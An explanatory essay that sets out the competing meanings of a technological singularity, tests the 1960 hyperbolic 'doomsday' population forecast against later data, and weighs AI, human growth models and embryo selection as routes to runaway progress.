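# Whether a technological singularity needs machine intelligence, and how to test and forecast one

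## What is meant by a singularity, and what each meaning would require

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that a technological singularity had begun, but they meant different things by it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) interprets Altman, who runs OpenAI, as meaning a gradual change that starts while people remain in control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, meant that AI was starting to speed up science as a whole, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

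A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history when progress becomes too fast, or those producing it become too intelligent, for earlier expectations to hold. The word comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a quantity has no finite value. For example, the function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole. An event horizon surrounds that centre, and no light from inside the horizon reaches an observer outside. Writers on technology have borrowed both the idea of growth without limit and the idea of a horizon that nobody can see past, and treating the two as one has caused a good deal of confusion.

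### Four senses of the word

The oldest use of the term does not involve machine intelligence. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary and does not separate von Neumann's words from his own. It comes directly after a remark that humanity might one day lose interest in science, so the context is the future of human concerns. Von Neumann was working on a theory of automata towards the end of his life and could easily have mentioned machines, but the only cause in Ulam's sentence is acceleration. This sense is easy to invoke but hard to refute, because Ulam gives no rate,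 no date and no test for when human affairs have stopped continuing "as we know them".

Good, a British statistician, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

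The definition is stricter than the argument needs. The loop depends only on skill at designing machines, so a machine that had this skill and lacked most others could start it. Even if a machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't establish how much better the next one will be, or how long the design will take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the sequence can continue and still level off.

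Writers now use separate terms for ideas that Good combined in one machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though people dispute the exact threshold. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round. Writers differ on how much human help this allows. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, applies the term to improvement without human supervision. Fortune (2025) explained "takeoff" as the moment at which AI begins to improve itself, and people who use the word disagree about whether a takeoff would be slow or fast. AGI does not by itself imply the rest, since a system could work at a human level for years and do little to speed up its own development.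 Self-improvement could also start without AGI, in a system that is good at AI research but poor at most other things.

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, dropped the condition that the superior mind must be a machine. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" as the cause. He counted AI, computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biologically improved brains as possible sources. He argued that once such minds drive progress, they will create still more intelligent minds in still less time. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded".

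Vinge knew the remark about von Neumann and thought it concerned "normal progress", which he did not consider a singularity, however fast it was. For him, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought the step from human to superhuman minds would be as large as the step from animals to humans. On this view, a singularity requires a change in who solves the problems, so a much richer world still run by the same human minds would not qualify.

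Vinge also expected progress under human direction to gradually stop. If machine minds proved impossible or far out of reach, he wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that further improvement needed. People would have very powerful hardware but no way to develop it further, in a golden age that was also "an end of progress". Vinge's refusal is therefore partly a choice of words and partly a claim about growth, and evidence can bear only on the claim about growth. Someone who rejects that claim has no strong reason to accept his choice of words.

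Vinge's paper also distinguishes two kinds of superhumanity, which matters for reading claims about AI. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a human-like mind that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" differs in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought strong superhumanity was the best guide to the world after the singularity. A very large number of fast copies of a human-level system might be weakly superhuman without ever becoming strongly superhuman.

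Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted a singularity by extending technological trends. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book on the subject, Kurzweil (2005) defined it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He held that the power of information technologies doubles about every year and that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, which would make it 1,024 times higher after a century. He expected the twenty-first century to bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He also predicted that computers would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and that people would merge with their technology, partly through tiny robots in the brain, until the nonbiological part of their intelligence predominated.

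Kurzweil was not quite consistent about how the merger relates to the singularity. In the chapter, the singularity is "the culmination of the merger" between biological thinking and technology. In the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, the merger is "just the precursor". The singularity itself comes when machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced human intelligence to follow, which he dated to 2045.

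Kurzweil stated explicitly that growth rates stay finite. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval, with no break at any point. Changing the graph's scale moves the curve's apparent "knee", where the line seems to turn upwards, so the shape of the curve gives no reason to choose 2045 or any other year. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. A formula that reaches infinity at a finite date needs hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

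### Where the senses conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, sorted the discussion into three schools on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, and he supports one of them. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's *accelerating change* school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

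Vinge's *event horizon* school expects minds better than human ones to make the future different in kind, and stranger than new gadgets alone could make it. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue would move requires playing at its level, and the same should hold for any mind above one's own.

The *intelligence explosion* school of Good and Yudkowsky holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

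A self-improvement loop becomes explosive only if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to k more, one improvement yields k in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. If k is 0.9, the series adds up to ten improvements in all and dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. AI can therefore be improving AI without any explosion, and evidence that it is doing so is not yet evidence about the size of k.

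Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of AI smarter than people. This conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts the results of work by minds that, on that claim, humans cannot predict. It also conflicts with the strong explosion claim, because progress made by minds running at the speed of transistors should depart from a trend that human engineers produced.

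Kurzweil had an answer to the second conflict. He agreed that machines would redesign themselves faster and faster, but he thought this would keep the trend going once people had become too slow to sustain it. In Yudkowsky's account, the same process would push progress above the trend. Observation could in principle decide between them. If machines take over the design of machines, a continuation of the old trend would support Kurzweil, while a sharp rise above it would support the explosion.

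The strong event-horizon claim looks the weakest. A person who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge didn't hold to the claim in practice either, and went on to describe minds that would communicate at very high bandwidth and copy and merge parts of themselves. Kurzweil also thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity, much as physicists draw conclusions about black holes they have never entered.

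Yudkowsky was wrong to credit Vinge with coining the word and to treat the event horizon as its original meaning, since Ulam's sentence is decades older and Vinge quotes it. Yudkowsky's version of the explosion is broader than Good's. He suggested that people with brain–computer interfaces would use their improved intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. Good's definition involves a machine, but the feedback he described could work through people with improved intelligence.

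Even where machines do all the work, the feedback loop can include more or less of the technology behind AI. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the types by what AI must improve. The first needs AI to improve only AI software, the second also needs it to improve chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs it to improve chip production as well. The three would unfold at different speeds, because building a new chip factory takes longer than training a new AI model.

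### What would count for and against each sense

A speaker who does not say which sense of "singularity" they mean can draw on evidence for all of them. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) explained Altman's remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself. That is close to Good's sense, and it requires different evidence from a claim that daily life is gradually changing. The table lists the four senses in the order they appeared. Where the original texts give no test, the last column derives one from the definition.

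| Sense | What must happen | Are machines in the definition? | What an observer would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating progress (1958) | Technology and ways of life change ever faster, until human affairs cannot continue in their known form | No, only technology in general | Major changes at ever shorter intervals, then institutions and habits that no longer work | A steady or falling pace of change over decades; fast change that leaves human affairs recognisable |
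| Intelligence explosion (1965) | A machine surpasses people at all intellectual work, including machine design, and its successors do the same to it | Yes, an ultraintelligent machine | Generations of machines, each the work of the one before, with large gains in ability | Machines that design their successors while the gains shrink from round to round |
| Superhuman minds (1993) | Minds of any origin exceed human intelligence and take over the driving of progress | No, AI is one source among several | Automation of higher and higher jobs and faster spread of ideas, then a sudden runaway that defeats earlier forecasts | Great technical wealth with no superhuman mind behind it; hardware progress that levels off for want of automated design |
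| Merger on an exponential trend (2005) | Information technology keeps doubling, people merge with it, and change outruns unenhanced minds | Not in the short definition; yes in the account of how it comes about | Smooth growth curves, human-level machines by the end of the 2020s, implants that extend thought | Doubling times that lengthen; capable machines that stay separate from people |

Only Good's definition requires an artificial mind. For the other senses, whether a singularity needs machine intelligence is an empirical question that depends on how far growth can go without it and how far people can improve themselves.

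The first step in judging a claim that a singularity is coming, or has begun, is to identify the event the speaker means and ask whether it could happen without AI. The next is to choose a measure of intelligence before the results are in, so that nobody can change the standard afterwards. One can then build a forecast from a past trend or from a model of the feedback loop, and write down in advance the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. When the forecast's date arrives, it should be scored alongside earlier forecasts. The statements of 2026 can then be judged by the same definitions, measures and rules as any other claim.

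## Runaway growth without machines

A mathematical model of growth can reach infinity without including machines. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted such a model to the human population and found that it reached infinity in November 2026. That date passed last month. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the population at around 8.3 billion. The forecast is the best available test of runaway growth without AI, because the curve fitted well for a long time and the reasons it failed are fairly clear.

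### How growth reaches infinity at a finite date

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same whatever the size of the population. If N is the number of people, t the time in years and a the growth rate, then

dN/dt = aN

The solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting number. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by a, or about 35 years at 2 percent a year, whether the population starts at a thousand or a billion.

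Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so that a = N/K for some constant K. Twice as many people then grow at twice the percentage rate:

dN/dt = N²/K

Dividing both sides by N² and integrating shows that 1/N falls along a straight line. If T is the date on which that line reaches zero, the solution is

N = K/(T − t)

and N is infinite at T. For N to double, T − t must halve, so every doubling takes half of the time that was left. With a hundred years to go, the next doubling takes fifty years, the one after it twenty-five, then twelve and a half. The doublings never run out, yet together they take exactly a hundred years. This is hyperbolic growth. The starting population and K determine the date, which lies K/N₀ years ahead.

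N can become infinite at a finite date T even if the exponent isn't exactly 2. If dN/dt = cN^(1+ε), with c a positive constant, this happens for any ε above zero, because the proportional growth rate keeps rising with N. A smaller ε only postpones T. At ε = 0, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by T at the latest.

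### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Competition for food increases, predators find prey more easily, and the population levels off along an S-shaped curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, objected that people differ because they can communicate. They can form coalitions until all of humanity is playing a game against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at removing hazards. Growth would then speed up as the population rose.

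To test the idea, they gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They chose the constants by least squares, a method that minimises the squared gaps between a curve and the data, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The exponent had an error of ±0.009, so the fit is very nearly the simple hyperbola derived above. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. The date had an error of ±5.5 years, so the choice of a particular Friday was a joke, though the decimal part of the fitted year does correspond to mid-November. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday.

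The three researchers claimed that, with the evidence available to each ruler, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards, which placed the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers of the day put the age of the universe at 24 billion years. They offered this as fun and conceded that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back. Still, the result shows that the curve could describe only part of human history.

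It is hard to say how seriously they meant the forecast. The subtitle makes it conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, and that he once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was itself a joke. The conditional claim is still worth testing because it gives a formula and a date.

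### Where the curve and the world parted

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' population estimates. The growth columns give the average rate per year since the row above.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth in the formula | Growth in the UN estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
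| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 7.0% | 1.2% |

The forecast did well for thirty years. Science printed letters calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), yet textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography kept citing it into the 1980s. A 1987 follow-up article listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the forecast in Science in October 2026. According to Nautilus, he found that hyperbolic growth had consistently been more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s.

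Sources differ by several years on when the world's population diverged from the formula. SciTechDaily dates it to about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the divergence at around 2000. These dates are based on population size, which showed the failure later than the growth rate did. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell, whereas the formula needed it to pass 2 percent in about 1977 and keep climbing. Because the population had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s, it was ahead of the curve, and this lead hid the slowdown for well over a decade. A check of the population total in 1987 would have supported the forecast, even though the accelerating growth it depended on had already ended.

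The immediate cause was a fall in births per woman, from an average of 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, according to World Bank figures. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. SciTechDaily puts today's rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level, though no global mechanism enforced the cut the researchers had asked for.

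Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, gave two further reasons in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The acceleration of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children, and once few children die, further declines add little growth. Human fertility also has a biological ceiling. The formula's growth rate was about 14 percent a year in 2020 and 25 percent by late 2022. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so matching the 2022 rate would have required every one of them to bear a child each year and nobody to die.

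The curve stopped because people wanted fewer children and births fell. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere want about two children, and calls this preference a "peoplo-stat" that humanity already had. The ceiling would have stopped the curve eventually, but in the 1990s the formula required only about 3 percent growth a year, a rate that several countries had sustained for decades.

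Economists explain the change in how many children people wanted as part of the growth process. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, summarises the account of Oded Galor, an economist known for a unified theory of growth. Parents divide their resources between having more children and educating each one. While technology changes slowly, schooling brings little benefit and extra farm workers are worth more. Once technology changes fast enough, education becomes more valuable, and parents have fewer children and school them longer. If that is right, the technical progress that the loop produced, rather than an outside shock, interrupted it by ending the behaviour it depended on.

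It is uncertain whether the world has dropped below replacement, the level of births at which each generation just replaces itself. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reports an analysis concluding that humanity is likely below it in 2026, for the first time. Nautilus puts fertility just above it and cites a United Nations projection of around 10 billion people by 2100. A population with many young people can keep growing for decades after births fall below replacement, so the analysis and the projection are compatible. Neither is consistent with a growth rate that rises as the population grows.

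Birchenall argued in Science that the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster had turned a temporary pattern into a universal law. He illustrated this with a mock forecast that if Japan's natural loss of 0.77 percent a year held everywhere, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. A constant loss at that rate would leave nearly two million people on that day, so his calculation must rest on some further assumption. He extended the warning to forecasts about AI, and Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes him as saying that current rates of progress can be real and important without inevitably leading to endless acceleration.

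On the predicted day, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference". Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a debate on whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Von Foerster's warning can hardly have caused the fall in births, since parents around the world chose to have fewer children for their own reasons.

### More people, more ideas

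In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the loop a firmer basis than von Foerster's loose idea of coalitions. Unlike a loaf of bread, an invention can be used by any number of people at once. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, doubling the population doubles the number of inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

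The other half of his model comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows until the food supply limits it. Let A be the level of technology, L the population and X the fixed amount of land. Output is AL^αX^(1−α), where α is a number below 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. The hyperbola then follows in four steps.

1. Output per person is A(X/L)^(1−α). Better technology raises it and a larger population lowers it.
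2. On Malthus's assumption, people multiply until output per person is back at subsistence. With X fixed, L must then be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so population grows at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology.
3. On the assumption about inventors, technology grows at a rate δL, where δ measures how inventive each person is.
4. Putting the two together, population grows at the rate δL/(1−α), which is proportional to L itself. That is dN/dt = N²/K again, with K = (1−α)/δ.

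Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates reaching back a million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in line with population for most of that time. His second test is more persuasive because it compares separate populations, whereas a curve through one world history can fit for many reasons. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off several populations from each other. Eurasia with Africa had the most inhabitants, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 the level of technology followed the same order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases are few, and the places also differed in climate, crops and animals, but the ranking still supports the mechanism.

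Ediev similarly thinks von Foerster's formula may have fit the data for so long because of a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge and knowledge improves survival, though that feedback could not sustain the acceleration indefinitely.

### Doubts about the deep past

The loop's duration is much less certain than its end. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted population growth using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found exponential growth at first, with a doubling time of about 2,000 years, then a gradual acceleration, and hyperbolic growth only from around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and supports this with a linear relation between population and the rise in atmospheric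 carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. In this century population departs from the hyperbolic curve, and his fit gives a peak around 2030 instead of a singularity. That peak is also an extrapolation from a fitted curve, and it conflicts with the United Nations' projection of further growth.

Birchenall's example from antiquity is consistent with a late start to hyperbolic growth. Someone who extended the trend of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, from 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The original formula is also inaccurate at its own starting point, giving about 95 million people for the time of Christ, while modern estimates start at around 170 million. Population has therefore grown less since then than the curve implies. The claim that growth was hyperbolic for two thousand years looks weak, and a claim of three hundred years looks much safer.

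Data on the world economy go back just as far but are worse. For most of history nobody recorded output, so scholars multiply a guess at the population by a guess at income near subsistence. The resulting series assumes Malthus's theory, so it can't be used to test it independently. Naudé goes further and fills in world output from the year 2 to 1699 by assuming that an industrial revolution needs six unlikely preconditions. Such numbers can illustrate a model of growth but aren't evidence for it.

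Two well-known forecasts depend on series of this kind. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output as a succession of steady exponential regimes: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, but growth never becomes infinite in this account. If the pattern continued, a new regime could appear within about a century, with an economy that doubled in days. Hanson called the suggestion weak, and it rests on only two past transitions.

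In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a stochastic version of the hyperbolic model, with random shocks at every step, to world output since 10,000 BCE. The model produces a range of possible futures, and the median date on which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman read the result as a sign that growth on the historical pattern is unstable, and did not expect output to become infinite. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted.

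Hanson's steps and Roodman's smooth acceleration describe the same past, and the early figures are too rough to show which is right. Hanson's account allows future growth to stay constant until something new starts the next regime, while Roodman's implies that growth should already be accelerating. The slow growth of recent decades fits Hanson's account better, but it also fits the simpler view that a real acceleration ended when births fell. A date of 2047 assumes that the old feedback still works or that something will restore it.

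### What could take the place of people

Kremer's loop requires an input that grows when output grows. For most of history that input was people, because more food supported more people, who produced more ideas. After births fell, higher output made people richer without increasing the population. If the number of inventors stays constant, step 3 gives a constant rate of technical progress, so technology grows exponentially but doesn't become infinite at a finite date. If new ideas also become harder to find, the rate declines. Societies can move a larger share of their people into research, but only up to 100%. Ordinary machines such as tractors don't restore the loop either, because they replace farm labour but don't produce new ideas.

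In a 2019 essay that he labelled very speculative, Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, argued that the world was on course for a singularity until about 1960, when more money stopped producing more researchers. He suggested that AI could put growth back on that course, because money would buy AI systems that do research, and the research would bring in more money. The systems would not need to be much cleverer than people, as long as output could buy more of them.

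The algebra supports him, given his assumptions. Suppose that population is constant, output is proportional to technology A, and a fixed share of output buys AI researchers at a fixed price. Their number then rises in proportion to A. If technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of AI researchers, as it was to the number of human inventors in Kremer's model, then dA/dt is proportional to A², and growth is again hyperbolic.

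The population was above von Foerster's curve in 1960 and stayed above it for another three decades, so he is wrong that it fell off the curve that year. But the growth rate did stop rising in the 1960s, which is what his argument needs. He also follows AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution was part of one long hyperbolic trend rather than a break in it. Yakovenko's refit contradicts this. If fossil fuels started the hyperbolic growth, ideas were only part of what drove it, and a world with far more researchers could still run short of energy.

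The argument's forecast depends on conditions that Alexander does not establish. AI has to replace people in all of research, not just most of it. Suppose a tenth of the work on each project, perhaps a laboratory procedure or a clinical trial, still needs people. Even infinitely fast AI could then only cut a project to a tenth of its duration. Research would become ten times faster once, and then the supply of people would limit it again.

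Ideas may also become harder to find as technology advances. If progress per researcher falls in proportion to A^β, the equation becomes dA/dt proportional to A^(2−β). A then becomes infinite at a finite date only if β is below 1. Growth is exponential if β equals 1 and slower if β is above 1. Alexander's essay has no estimate of β, which is also decisive in the narrower models of AI improving AI.

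The history of population suggests another weak point in the algebra above, which assumes that a fixed share of output goes to AI research. In the 1960s, people stopped turning extra income into extra children because they preferred something else, not because they had reached a food or biological limit. The owners of output could likewise decide to spend it on things other than AI research, or governments could decide for them. Software copies itself far faster than people raise children, but each running copy needs chips and electricity. The speed at which factories and power stations can be built therefore limits how fast the number of running copies can grow, much as fertility limited population growth.

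Runaway growth does not mathematically require machines, and for about three centuries people alone came close to producing it, but they no longer do. Restoring the feedback loop now requires something that can do the work of inventors and that economic output can buy in growing numbers. AI is the obvious candidate. A restored loop would show up in the growth rate of the whole economy, and the economist William Nordhaus has devised tests for it. The remaining alternative to AI is to make existing inventors better instead of more numerous.

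## Routes through smarter people and smarter groups

If births no longer supply a growing number of inventors, better inventors might make up for it. Vinge's definition of a singularity doesn't specify where the superior mind comes from, and he saw four ways one could arise: AI, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biology. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, a term that now also covers biological improvement.

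Vinge thought amplification was "a much easier road" to superhumanity than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in people. Engineers can extend something that works, while AI researchers must first find out what a mind is and then build one. Amplification was also already under way, often without its developers recognising it. In 1993 Vinge guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Amplification therefore starts from a high level, but how far it can go is a separate question.

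Vinge admitted that the first three routes all depend on better computer hardware, so only biology could still work if hardware stopped improving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to the book, lists his five paths as AI, whole brain emulation (running a copy of a particular brain on a computer), biological improvement, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

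Both men took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them will succeed. This inference is weaker than it looks because the routes may not be independent. If each of Vinge's four routes had an even chance and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 94 percent. If the three that need hardware succeeded or failed together, it would be 75 percent. A reader in the discussion under *SRG 4*, a later instalment of the same guide, made the same objection, saying that there are few real paths and they are not independent.

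A route can also produce superhuman minds without runaway progress. Whether progress runs away depends on how much each round of improvement adds, how long the round takes, and whether the people or groups it improves can carry out the next round faster.

### Embryo selection

The best-studied biological method starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which often yields several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, a sum of the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

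In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, gives the main estimate, which is that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average compared with choosing one at random. This figure comes from a simulation of ten million couples and assumes that the relevant genetic differences between one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. It also assumes a score that measures those differences perfectly, which nobody had.

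A standard approximation shows how much the result depends on the quality of the score:

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × i(n)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides by 2 because siblings vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people. The last term, i(n), is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

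| Variance the score predicts | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Most of the published disagreement is about which row to use. The bottom row reproduces Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern assumed that common variants explain at least a third of the variance, which gave an upper bound of about 9 points from ten embryos. He found that the best polygenic score available in 2016 would give about 3. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that the technology of the day would give an average gain of about 2.5 points, and stressed that the outcome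 for any one child is very uncertain. In the large real families they studied, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) reports that clinics already offer parents polygenic scores meant to identify "intelligent" embryos, although substantial clinical uncertainty remains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that one American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising a gain of more than six IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critic's simulation, puts the ceiling close to that, at about 6 points from ten embryos with the best predictor one could hope for. The critic compares this with the 8 points by which one person's score can differ between two sittings of a test.

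A score can look better than it is because it picks up advantages that run in families. Parents with certain variants may also have more money or more books, and those advantages don't distinguish one of their embryos from another. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies' claims, therefore calls for testing how well scores predict differences between siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) did this with two groups of siblings and attributed most of its score's predictive power to direct genetic effects. That answers part of the criticism, but the score belongs to a commercial product, so independent replication matters more than usual. Live Science (2026) points out that embryo selection has no agreed standard of accuracy and that little compels companies to disclose the studies behind their products. Nobody has yet tested a generation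 of selected children, and the evidence comes mostly from models, as the 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* notes.

### Why a generation limits the loop

Suppose a country offers selection to every couple in 2027, and each round adds 11.5 points. The first children are born in 2028 and start work as researchers at 25, in 2053. They improve the method and use it for their own children, who start work in about 2079. The third generation would start in 2105, so this century would see two rounds of improved researchers and a total gain of 23 points. If each round added 2.5 points, the figure from Karavani and colleagues, the total gain would be 5 points.

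Better researchers can work faster, but they can't shorten the time each generation takes to grow up. If a round consists of five years of research and 25 years of growing up, and every generation halves the research time, the rounds take 30 years, 27.5 years, 26.25 years and so on. No round takes less than 25 years, so ten of them take more than 250. Hyperbolic growth needs rounds that shrink towards zero. If each round multiplied research ability by the same factor, growth would be exponential at best.

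Ordinary geneticists could improve the scores in the meantime, since they need more data and computing power more than they need higher IQs. But better scores only move a country down the rows of the table, and it can't move past the last row.

One round of selection could still matter a good deal. On a normal distribution, about 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Raising everybody's score by 11.5 points would make such people more than nine times as common, while raising it by 2.5 points would make them 1.7 times as common. If great discoveries come mostly from people at that level, the 11.5-point gain would greatly enlarge the supply of inventors, but only once. It would also require nearly all couples to take part, and IVF accounts for only about one in forty births in the United States. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects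 over fifty years.

Measured IQ rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but runaway growth did not follow. The rise amounts to 7.5 points in 25 years, three times what Karavani and colleagues expected from a round of selection. Researchers dispute its causes, which may include nutrition, lead exposure and family size. The comparison is rough, because part of the rise may reflect familiarity with tests more than intelligence.

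Shulman and Bostrom described a way to fit many rounds of embryo selection into one human generation. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm in six months or less, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Ten rounds might take five years. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the method, puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations of 15 IQ points each. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The entry cites a median forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus that the first live birth from such cells will happen by 2033. The method would also need many donors to avoid the effects of inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raise them.

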